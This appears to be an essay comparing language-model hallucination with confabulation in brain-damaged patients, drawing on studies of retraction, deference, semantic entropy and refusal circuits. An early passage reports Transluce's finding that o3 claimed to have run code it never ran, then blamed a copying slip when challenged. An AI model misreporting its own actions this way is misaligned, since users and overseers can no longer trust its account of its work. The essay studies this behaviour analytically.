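*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictive processing to design a hallucination detector. The detector measures how much retrieved text changes a model's predictions. A small change is supposed to indicate that the model is relying on its prior rather than the evidence. But the predictions will also change little when the text confirms a correct answer the model would have given anyway, so the size of the change doesn't establish whether the answer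 is true.

An agent's statements about its own actions raise a further difficulty. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, describes tests of a reasoning model from OpenAI. o3 had no tool for running code, but it often generated claims that it had run some, sometimes on its own laptop. In one conversation, it produced a supposedly prime number and a claim to have tested it with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3's reply attributed the error to a slip in copying the result.

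The model received no action feedback here because it had taken no action. Its context still contained a sentence reporting one, and that sentence would read the same whether or not a program ran. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes the general problem in terms of predictive processing: a false signal is hardest to catch when it closely resembles genuine evidence. Ordinary software can catch this false report by comparing it with the log of tools the model actually used.

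Transluce suggested several causes. One was that o3 could not see the reasoning it had written in earlier turns, so it had no record of how it had found the number when a user asked. OpenAI's later *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early, experimental method for training models to report broken instructions and unintended shortcuts.

### Correcting an answer without outside help

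A model may already have the information it needs to correct itself. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three small models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, then put each one back after its question and let the model continue.

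The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. The highest rate was 26%, for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, while Olmo2-7B retracted 1.5% on another. Between 77% and 99% of the answers the models did retract were wrong.

Yang and Jia then trained linear probes on unrelated questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probes were poor at detecting errors in the models' own answers but good at predicting which answers the models would retract. A model tended to retract an answer when its internal activity resembled the activity that accompanied wrong answers to the unrelated questions, but most of its own wrong answers did not produce that pattern. When Yang and Jia pushed the activity toward that pattern, the models retracted over 70% of all answers. Pushing it the other way almost eliminated retractions.

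So these models had an internal error signal that affected what they wrote, but the signal was inaccurate. Training them to retract wrong answers worked mainly by making the signal more accurate. Lasting correction, from training, therefore improved the models' momentary correction, and they needed no body or new contact with the world while answering. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves to reject an answer, so the low retraction rates they found do not carry over to the leading systems of 2026.

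### Keeping an answer and giving in to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how models respond to outside correction. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final choice. They showed Gemma its first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

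Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Showing Gemma the answer also raised its confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. In the birthday example, this would be like treating "May" as more likely because the software had selected it.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was only copying the answer it was shown. On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected this 74.5% of the time, so it was still using the question. They also told Gemma that the visible answer to the latitude question had come from another model. The effect of visibility then disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

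This result counts against one part of the active-inference account. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that a model's output becomes part of its sensory input with nothing to distinguish the two, and compared this to the delusion of control, in which people experience their own actions as coming from outside. But in a chat, labels show who wrote each message, and Gemma treated an answer labelled as its own differently from the same kind of answer labelled as another model's.

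Advice against the first answer had too much influence. Bayes's rule says how much it should have. If *c* is Gemma's confidence in its first answer and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, its confidence after contrary advice should be

new confidence = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes's rule lowers its confidence to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. Gemma should be less sure but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence shifted on average about 2.6 times as much as it should have. A shift of that size would take it from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the first answer had only slightly more effect than Bayes's rule allows.

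An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so their advice should not change an answer. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, the model switched more than half the time on such advice if its initial confidence was below 77%. Across advisers of all accuracies, contrary advice changed 85% of hidden answers but only 39% of visible ones.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that post-training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but note that simple deference would also make agreement affect them too strongly. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency to keep visible answers. All these models are now old, and newer ones may balance the two tendencies differently.

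### Patients who hold on to a false story

The retired psychiatrist Schnider describes kept believing she was at work, although she received every kind of signal that the models lack and could walk out and look for her patients. A living body in constant contact with the world therefore does not always prevent confabulation, and her case is evidence against the idea that embodiment alone would stop models from hallucinating.

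Gemma resembles the patient only when nobody contradicts it. She kept her belief despite the evidence around her, while Gemma often abandoned an earlier answer that was hidden from it after receiving worthless advice. Harnad drew the same contrast between patients and chatbots. If we describe both in terms of precision, the patient gives contrary evidence too little weight and the model gives it too much, so a remedy for one could make the other worse.

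The cases of Henry and o3 are more alike. When challenged about his children, Henry said he had adopted them. When challenged about its prime number, o3 attributed the problem to a copying slip. Each reply accepted the awkward fact but added a second invention that preserved the first. A missing error signal cannot explain the second invention, because both Henry and o3 had already received the objection.

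Models' attachment to visible answers has a better parallel in healthy people. Kumaran and colleagues cite experiments in which people judge which way a field of dots is moving and then estimate the exact direction. Their estimates lean towards their earlier judgement. Researchers have also found that people favour options they believe they chose themselves. Experimenters can vary whose choice it was in both people and models, which they cannot do with the clinical parallels.

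### How much the missing signal explains

A chat model that has written a wrong birthday cannot find the right one by writing more, because it receives no outside correction. The lack of correction does not explain why the model gave a date in the first place. It also cannot explain why hallucination rates differ so widely on the AA-Omniscience test, since none of the models tested receives correction.

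The complaint that models have no contact with the world also doesn't explain errors that persist after a correction, such as the mention of witnesses who were not in the transcript. In such cases the question is how much weight the model gave the evidence, and the comparison with perception is more useful there.

The suggestion about orderly training documents is still active inference's most useful contribution here, because an experiment could distinguish it from the statistical account. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same text, with every document clearly labelled by source, date and genre for only one copy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the labelled copy should confuse fiction with fact less often. The theorem about pretraining gives no reason to expect that copy to do better on birthdays that appear only once in the training text.

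## Filling gaps in memory, in patients and in models

A model that never learned someone's birthday may supply one anyway, and some patients with memory loss do much the same when a nurse asks about their weekend. The common description of both as filling a gap is only partly true of patients. Much of what they say happened to them at some other time, and other patients with severe memory loss don't confabulate at all.

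### A patient who placed himself in 1976

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. C drank a bottle of whisky a day. His doctors diagnosed Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually in heavy drinkers.

One August in the early 2000s, C said that it was December 1976 and that he was 42. He said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster and had worked the previous year as an aircraft technician. The marriage was real, but he and his wife had separated long ago, and he had done the job 30 years earlier. He also named Margaret Thatcher as prime minister and Richard Nixon as president. Neither held office in 1976, and their terms never overlapped, so C was not simply reliving one year.

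*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* summarises a theory that confabulations are true memories displaced in time. The theory fits the marriage and the job, but other answers fit it less well. C believed that his brother had moved abroad and that they had not met in years, but the brother visited him every week. After about ten weeks in a central London hospital, C said he had been there for two days and that it was near the Essex coast.

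Patients who confabulate often recall a habit as if it were a recent event. A hospital patient asked about yesterday may say that he went to work, as he did on thousands of earlier days. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes an experiment in which participants saw some items once and others four times. Patients who confabulated mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen only once, but amnesic patients without confabulation did not. In an earlier study by the same group, less than 5% of the confabulations were bizarre or fantastic.

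Korsakoff's syndrome is one of several causes of confabulation. Another is a burst aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) in the anterior communicating artery, beneath the frontal lobes, which is what Schnider's retired psychiatrist had. Head injuries, brain inflammation and Alzheimer's disease can also lead to it.

Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which answer a direct question, from spontaneous ones, which need no prompting. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer similarly distinguished spontaneous confabulation in 1901 from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Patients may act on their spontaneous confabulations. Schnider describes a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her.

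A chatbot normally produces text only when prompted, so its errors look more like provoked confabulations than spontaneous ones. Healthy people sometimes produce provoked confabulations too, so the resemblance gives no particular reason to compare models with people who have brain damage.

### Why memory loss is not enough

Confabulation can stop while the memory loss continues, which suggests that it doesn't simply fill gaps. Kopelman's patient F, a 47-year-old receptionist with Korsakoff's syndrome, confabulated profusely when she entered hospital and stopped within about a month. When Kopelman's team tested her later, her IQ was 115, but her memory score was still below 50, on a scale where 100 is average. Spontaneous confabulation usually fades within nine months to three years, though provoked confabulations often continue.

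Comparisons between patients support the same conclusion. The Confabulation Battery is a set of questions about a person's life, the present time and place, and general knowledge. Most people should answer "I don't know" to some of them, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living. C said he was a chauffeur. Higher scores mean more confabulated answers.

| Subject of the questions | C | D (temporal lobe damage) | E (frontal lobe damage) | Two healthy people (average) |
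|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about one's own life | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Events in one's own life | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present time and place | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Own life, proper answer "I don't know" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| General knowledge, proper answer "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

D had damage to both temporal lobes, which are essential for memory, but invented nothing about his or her own life. A brain scan showed that C's frontal lobes had shrunk, and Kopelman thinks this is why C's confabulation persisted. Theories differ on what the frontal damage disrupts, but most propose a failure to select or check memories. The patients do not divide perfectly into those who confabulate and those who don't, since Kopelman classes E as non-confabulating despite two raised scores.

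C's general-knowledge scores complicate the comparison between him and a chatbot. He confabulated about his marriage, his job and the date, but he did no worse than the healthy participants on impersonal facts, which are what people usually ask models about. An earlier patient, AB, also confabulated about general knowledge, so the pattern is not universal.

Researchers also dispute how much memory a patient must have left to confabulate. *A neurophenomenological model* holds that confabulation requires a partly working hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories. According to the paper, patients who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides become amnesic but do not confabulate. Schnider replies that patients can confabulate even with extensive hippocampal damage and extremely severe amnesia. Both sides accept that a patient can have amnesia without confabulating.

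### What a gap is when nothing was ever experienced

C had lived through his last Christmas, but his memory of it was missing or unreachable, and he had decades of other Christmases to put in its place. A language model has not lived through any such series of events. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* gives two reasons why a model may lack a fact: the fact was absent from the training text, or the model learned it poorly. Only poor learning is somewhat like forgetting, because a fact absent from the training text was never learned.

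A chatbot may invent an answer even when there is nothing to know. In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, the blogger hilariusbookbinder made up the phrase "13 monkeys in a blender" and asked the chatbot Grok what it meant. Grok explained it as a darkly humorous image of chaos and mentioned a Reddit post and a fiction website where it supposedly appeared. The blogger found no trace of either. The right answer, as with the question about Monroe's father, was "I don't know".

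Invented citations differ from displaced memories in a similar way. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each made up a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. The titles used ordinary words for a title, but no dissertation with any of those titles existed. C's marriage was a real event that he assigned to the wrong decade. A relative could have told his doctors when it took place, and they could have learned something true about his life from his mistake. An invented citation doesn't refer to any work, so a reader who looks it up doesn't learn about one.

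Models also make mistakes that look more like displacement. In Yang and Jia's experiments, a model wrongly named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. She represented New York in the Senate but was born in Chicago, so the model attached a real person to the wrong relation. Unlike C, who misplaced something he had lived through, the model misplaced an association between a name and a city.

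Researchers with access to a model's training text could find out how common each kind of error is by searching the text for each false reference, both whole and in parts. If the complete reference existed but belonged to another question, "displaced" would be a fair description. If they found only the parts, the model would have assembled something new.

### Two definitions that disagree

Engineers who adopt the word "confabulation" do not agree on which errors it covers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses to select tokens. In the paper's example, a model was asked repeatedly what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, the correct mutation,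 and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

Hazel Kim and colleagues, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite. They take questions that a model gets wrong and ask them again in different ways. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no version produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If the model still never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they label the question "expressed uncertainty" and do not count it as a hallucination.

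| Answers to repeated questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong (sotorasib) | Confabulation, when wrong | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, but different each time | Confabulation | Confabulation, if the model never expresses doubt |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not confabulation | Confabulation, if the model never expresses doubt |

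The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation under one definition but cannot be one under the other, because a single correct answer rules it out. If the model answers G12C the first time, Kim and colleagues would not classify the question as an error. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford co-wrote both papers, so the difference is not a dispute between rival camps.

Patients behave in both ways, so clinical usage does not settle the matter. The blogger hilariusbookbinder retells Oliver Sacks's account of Mr Thompson, a former grocer with Korsakoff's syndrome. Within moments, Thompson took Sacks for a customer, an old friend, a kosher butcher and a car mechanic. His answers kept changing, as the first definition requires. Schnider's psychiatrist held on to a single false idea, which is closer to the second definition.

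### Measuring how much the answers vary

Farquhar and colleagues detect arbitrary answers by asking a model the same question ten times. Another model, GPT-3.5, then compares the answers in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France, although the words differ. If *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer has meaning *c*, then

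semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the meanings. The full method calculates *P*(*c*) from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the share of the ten answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers G12C six times and G12D four times. The entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67 nats

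Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0 nats, a 9–1 split about 0.33, and ten answers with ten different meanings about 2.30.

The formula does not use the correct answer, so six wrong answers and four right ones would also give 0.67. If the model answered G12D all ten times, the entropy would be 0 and the method would miss the error. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and regard consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text, as a separate problem with a different cause.

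Researchers tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% both for entropy calculated from the wording alone and for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. The models are now old, and the researchers withheld helpful passages to induce more errors.

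Grouping answers by meaning also requires judgement. A model sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998 as the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. The method put these answers in separate groups and so wrongly flagged a confabulation.

### What rephrasing can recover

Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other factual questions. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases that added no hints, with several answering instructions and five token-selection settings. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the true share.

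When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The labelling rule is lenient, because one expression of doubt under any condition is enough to change the label, but the added instruction still made a large difference. Permission to admit ignorance should make much less difference to patients if they have the strong feeling of being right that *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes.

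Kim and colleagues interpret a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. That may often be so, but lucky guesses could produce the same label. A model that guesses, with an independent 5% chance of being right each time, has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. For the typical semantic illusion in the experiment, only 13–17% of the paraphrases produced a correct answer. A stricter test would require the right answer to appear more often than plausible wrong ones.

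### What existing methods catch and correct

The same paper includes an audit of 91 text-model papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% used the word for text that departs from a source, and 4% used it for text that contradicts itself. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

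Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the other methods corrected almost none. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of semantic illusions and 4% of confabulations.

Some of this difference comes from how the questions were labeled. A wrong answer should be easier to fix when the model sometimes answers the question correctly than when it never does. Kim and colleagues reply that they gave the methods only the original question, not the paraphrases. This rules out an unfair advantage for the methods, but the questions the model sometimes answered correctly were still easier.

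The seven uncertainty-based methods also gave their highest hallucination scores to questions labelled "expressed uncertainty". Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because by their definition those questions do not involve hallucination. This seems too harsh, because a question gets the label if the model expresses doubt under any condition, so the answer a method examined may have been false and stated without doubt.

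Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used the model's internal activity detected confabulations best, and those based on expressions of doubt in the model's wording did worst. The poor result is expected when the wording contains no such expressions.

### Are false answers better stories?

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) define the word differently, as an impulse to turn incomplete information into a coherent story. They argue that people do this too and that it helps them communicate, so they see model confabulation as a potential resource as well as a fault.

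To test the idea, they trained a classifier to recognise stories posted on Reddit, then applied it to true and false replies in three collections of dialogue. The classifier's score is the probability that a reply is a story.

| Collection | False replies | True replies | Who wrote the false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | People |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | People and older models |
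| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | ChatGPT |

False replies scored higher for story-likeness on average in all three collections. The difference was largest where people had written the false replies, at least in part, and smallest for ChatGPT, at 0.017, or about a tenth of the normal variation between replies. Story-like replies also tended to be more coherent, but story-likeness explained less than 1% of the variation in coherence. The results suggest that people who stray from the facts tend to tell stories, but are weak evidence that language models do the same.

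A story can also contain more errors simply because it makes more specific claims than a plain reply, and each could be wrong. Sui and colleagues would need to compare replies with the same number of claims to separate this effect from a storytelling impulse.

### Does a model believe what it says?

Confabulating patients believe their stories even when they see evidence against them, which is why the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation "honest lying". Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* describes Mr K., a 73-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who told a nurse that he and his wife had flown to Hungary for the weekend. His wife had died five years earlier, and he had not left his care home for months.

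In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject this picture for models. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike a lie, which is told to hide the truth. They argue that developers design language models to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, not to be accurate. If so, even a model's true statements are bullshit, and "confabulation" wrongly suggests a sincere attempt to remember.

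hilariusbookbinder objects that models do not string random assertions together. They have information about the world, and their errors connect pieces of it in an orderly way. But bullshit need not be random. A salesman who knows nothing about a car can describe it fluently and consistently, and Frankfurt's definition would still apply to him.

Post-training offers a better reply to the charge that models are indifferent to truth. The charge fits pretraining, but developers can afterwards reward correct answers and abstention, so truth can influence the model. How much it does depends on how they grade guesses.

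Other replies draw on evidence that models represent truth internally. Yang and Jia found an error signal inside models that was inaccurate but still affected whether the models retracted an answer. This effect is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth.

A bullshitter may also know the truth and ignore it, so it matters what the signal indicates when a model makes a false statement. Most wrong answers did not trigger it, so by this measure they were closer to sincere mistakes than to lies. Yet the same models contradicted those answers when asked separate questions. Sui and colleagues also cite work that found the reverse mismatch, in which a model's answer disagrees with what its internal activity indicates is true. No single description, whether sincere mistake, lie or indifference to the truth, is likely to fit every false statement.

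Contradictory answers do not by themselves rule out belief. According to Scientific American, patients move easily between rational thought and false beliefs without being able to tell them apart. We credit them with belief largely because of how they act. One patient in *A neurophenomenological model*, for example, tried to leave the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting downstairs to take him to buy clothes.

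A chatbot that only writes text gives us little evidence of this kind, but an agent with tools gives more. An agent that names a nonexistent file and later tries to open it is at least relying on its own statement, as the patient did when he went to find the taxi.

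## Checking an answer before giving it, in patients and in models

Theories that attribute confabulation to a failed check differ on what the check examines and how early it happens. Those details determine what would count as the same check in a language model.

### What the check might examine

A woman on a train wonders whether she locked her front door or only thought about it. To tell which, she needs reality monitoring, which the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye studied. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) explains their theory that memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. If the woman remembers a cold key and a neighbour saying hello, she will conclude that she locked the door. But she may mistake an imagined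 scene for a real one if it came to mind vividly and without effort. On this theory, people confabulate when they judge such clues badly.

Schnider proposes an earlier check on whether a memory applies to the present, not where it came from. His evidence comes from a picture task with two runs. In the first, people watch a long series of pictures and report each one that recurs, which they can do by familiarity alone. In the second, they see the same pictures again and must report only those that recur within that run. Every picture is now familiar. When a boat appears for the first time in the second run, the correct answer is "no", even though the person saw it in the first.

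Healthy people find this easy, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do as well in the second run as in the first. Patients who act on their confabulations say "yes" wrongly far more often in the second run, even though their break between runs is 30 to 60 minutes and healthy people's is one minute. The more of these errors they make, the more confused they are about the date, the place and their situation. Patients whose performance on the task recovered also stopped confabulating.

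Recordings from healthy people showed a distinctive electrical signal 200–300 milliseconds after a picture like the boat, and signals linked to recognition at 400–600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain marks a memory as irrelevant to the present before the person recognises what it is. If this filter fails, any thought that comes to mind feels current, as when the retired psychiatrist left therapy to see her patients.

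He traces the filter to extinction, the process by which an animal stops responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. In one experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when it changed. The psychiatrist similarly kept expecting patients who were never there.

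A third theory, from Morris Moscovitch and others in Toronto, includes both an early check and a late one. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, the early check produces a feeling that a memory is right, and the late one is deliberate search and verification. In the late check, a man who first thinks he is 42 may remember that his daughter is 30 and correct himself. A patient could confabulate because a wrong memory feels right or because he never verifies it.

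### Evidence that separates the theories

The site of the damage does not settle the matter. Schnider's patients had damage to the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, or to areas directly connected to it. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* links confabulation to much the same region, but reports that this link led researchers to see the region as critical to strategic retrieval.

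Comparisons between patients are more informative. Schnider found that confabulating patients did no worse on tests of planning and mental control than other patients with equally severe amnesia. They should have done worse if confabulation came from a failure of deliberate checking. Johnson and colleagues, and Schnider in unpublished data, also found no difference between the two groups on tests in which people consciously work out the source of a memory.

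Schnider's task sometimes predicted confusion poorly when researchers selected patients by a single disease instead of matching them for severity of amnesia. One patient was so wary of the second run that he answered "no" to every picture, which hid his problem. When the researchers told him that correct "yes" answers would also count, he made the usual errors. Some patients fail both Schnider's task and a task that requires telling similar pictures apart, so the same person may have more than one faulty check.

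*Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about the personal past, present and future but not about impersonal facts. A general failure to check answers should affect both. La Corte and colleagues attribute the pattern to a disturbed awareness of time, and Schnider considers this idea compatible with his filter. Such a disturbance could affect personal memories more because they go out of date more easily than facts such as the capital of France.

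Schnider's filter therefore has good support, but mainly for patients who act on their confabulations. By his own account, only a fairly small proportion of patients who give false answers in conversation have a faulty filter. A chatbot's errors are more like those false answers, so the best-supported human mechanism explains the kind of confabulation that is less relevant to chatbots.

### A default refusal inside Claude

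De Boer and colleagues write that language models have "no built-in fact-checking" and lack intrinsic monitoring of their own thinking. They allow, however, that advanced models show some rudimentary self-monitoring. Research on the internal workings of models shows that the claim about fact-checking needs qualifying.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a relevant mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on their site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They divided the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

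The first example was Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Haiku. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, Haiku wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

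When a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the default, and Haiku replies "Basketball". To test this, the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

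The same mechanism can let a made-up answer through. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is famous but not his. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, although the model did not have the right title ready. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

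Haiku therefore has a check, but it applies to the subject of the question, not the answer. This may help explain why models invent references, a question the theory of pretraining leaves open. A famous author's name can switch off the default refusal even if the model cannot retrieve a title.

If many inventions arise this way, assistants should invent most about moderately famous people, whose names they recognise but about whom they have learned little. The theorem about pretraining suggests that base models instead make more errors the rarer the fact. Researchers could test both predictions by ranking people by how often they appear in the training text, then asking a base model and the assistant made from it about each person.

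The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. In their interventions, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and they had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects.

### Familiarity in patients and in Claude

Schnider's patients and Haiku both mistake familiarity for more specific knowledge. When a picture looks familiar, the patients conclude that they have already seen it in this run. Haiku recognizes Karpathy's name and answers as if it also had the title.

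But the two checks have opposite defaults. In Schnider's account, a signal marks the memories that do not apply to the present, so without that signal every memory passes the check. Haiku refuses by default and answers when a familiarity signal suppresses the refusal, so losing that signal makes it refuse more. Haiku makes up an answer when the signal is present but the knowledge it should indicate is missing.

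Recollective confabulation, a rarer condition, matches this better. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* describes it as a false feeling of familiarity that a person justifies using otherwise intact powers of recollection. In both this condition and Haiku, the error starts with a false familiarity signal, and a plausible story follows. However, Anthropic's researchers found the circuit by tracing activity inside the model, so the likeness explains the error only after the fact.

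A patient or a model can say "I don't know" even when no check has found a gap in their knowledge. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a preliminary note, Isaac Kauvar told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. Features for playing a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response. A patient who denies knowing something may also be playing a role, but Kauvar could trace Haiku's answer partly to the role it was given.

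### Switching refusal on and off

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's small open model Gemma 2. They asked the model about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively for one group. The best "known" feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men*, while the best "unknown" feature responded to the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

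Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, so researchers can strengthen it by adding that direction:

new activity = old activity + *α* × direction

where *α* sets the strength. In the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, adding the "unknown" direction produced refusals to almost 100% of questions about unknown things. It also made the model refuse to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction had a weaker effect and reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one case it turned a refusal into an invention, and the model said that Wilson Brown, a made-up player, was born on 1 August 1994.

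These additions were about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so they could have disrupted more than the intended signal. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by altering the model's parameters so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction. This change is the closest thing in these studies to brain damage. The altered model kept its general ability to produce text but refused far less often.

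They had found the directions in the base model, the version Google had not trained as an assistant, yet the same directions controlled refusal in the assistant. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new behaviour. This fits the statistical account, in which pretraining does not reward abstaining but post-training can.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention components collect information about a name and carry it to the answer. Adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar.

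A model can recognize an entity and still state something false about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends the work beyond English, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic. The familiarity mechanism worked the same way on this false answer as on correct ones.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty in cases where the assistant did answer. In an earlier, 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. It also responded to ordinary sentences about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The model's activations therefore carried some information that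 its answer was likely to be wrong, but it answered anyway. Like the error signal that Yang and Jia found, this feature was useful but far from reliable.

The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. All of these models, including Haiku, are old by late-2026 standards, and a model that reasons before answering may depend less on a quick judgement about a name.

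### Can a model tell its own words from a user's?

A model cannot use a familiarity check to determine who introduced a claim into a conversation. It needs something like reality monitoring for that. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise a transcript, the summary includes an invented officer, and the lawyer then asks for a brief. If the model treats the officer as part of the material the lawyer supplied, it will use its own invention as evidence in the brief. This kind of failure could explain how an error persists, but not how it began.

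Ranjan and colleagues tested this ability with a task from research on people. A model sees either two words, and copies the second, or one word and a blank, which it fills in. Given "bread" and a blank, it might write "butter". It later says whether the second word was "external" (supplied to it) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The six open models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

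In the first experiment, the models judged each word straight after writing it. All six recognised their own words 100% of the time. The blank was still in the text just before the question, so they hardly needed memory.

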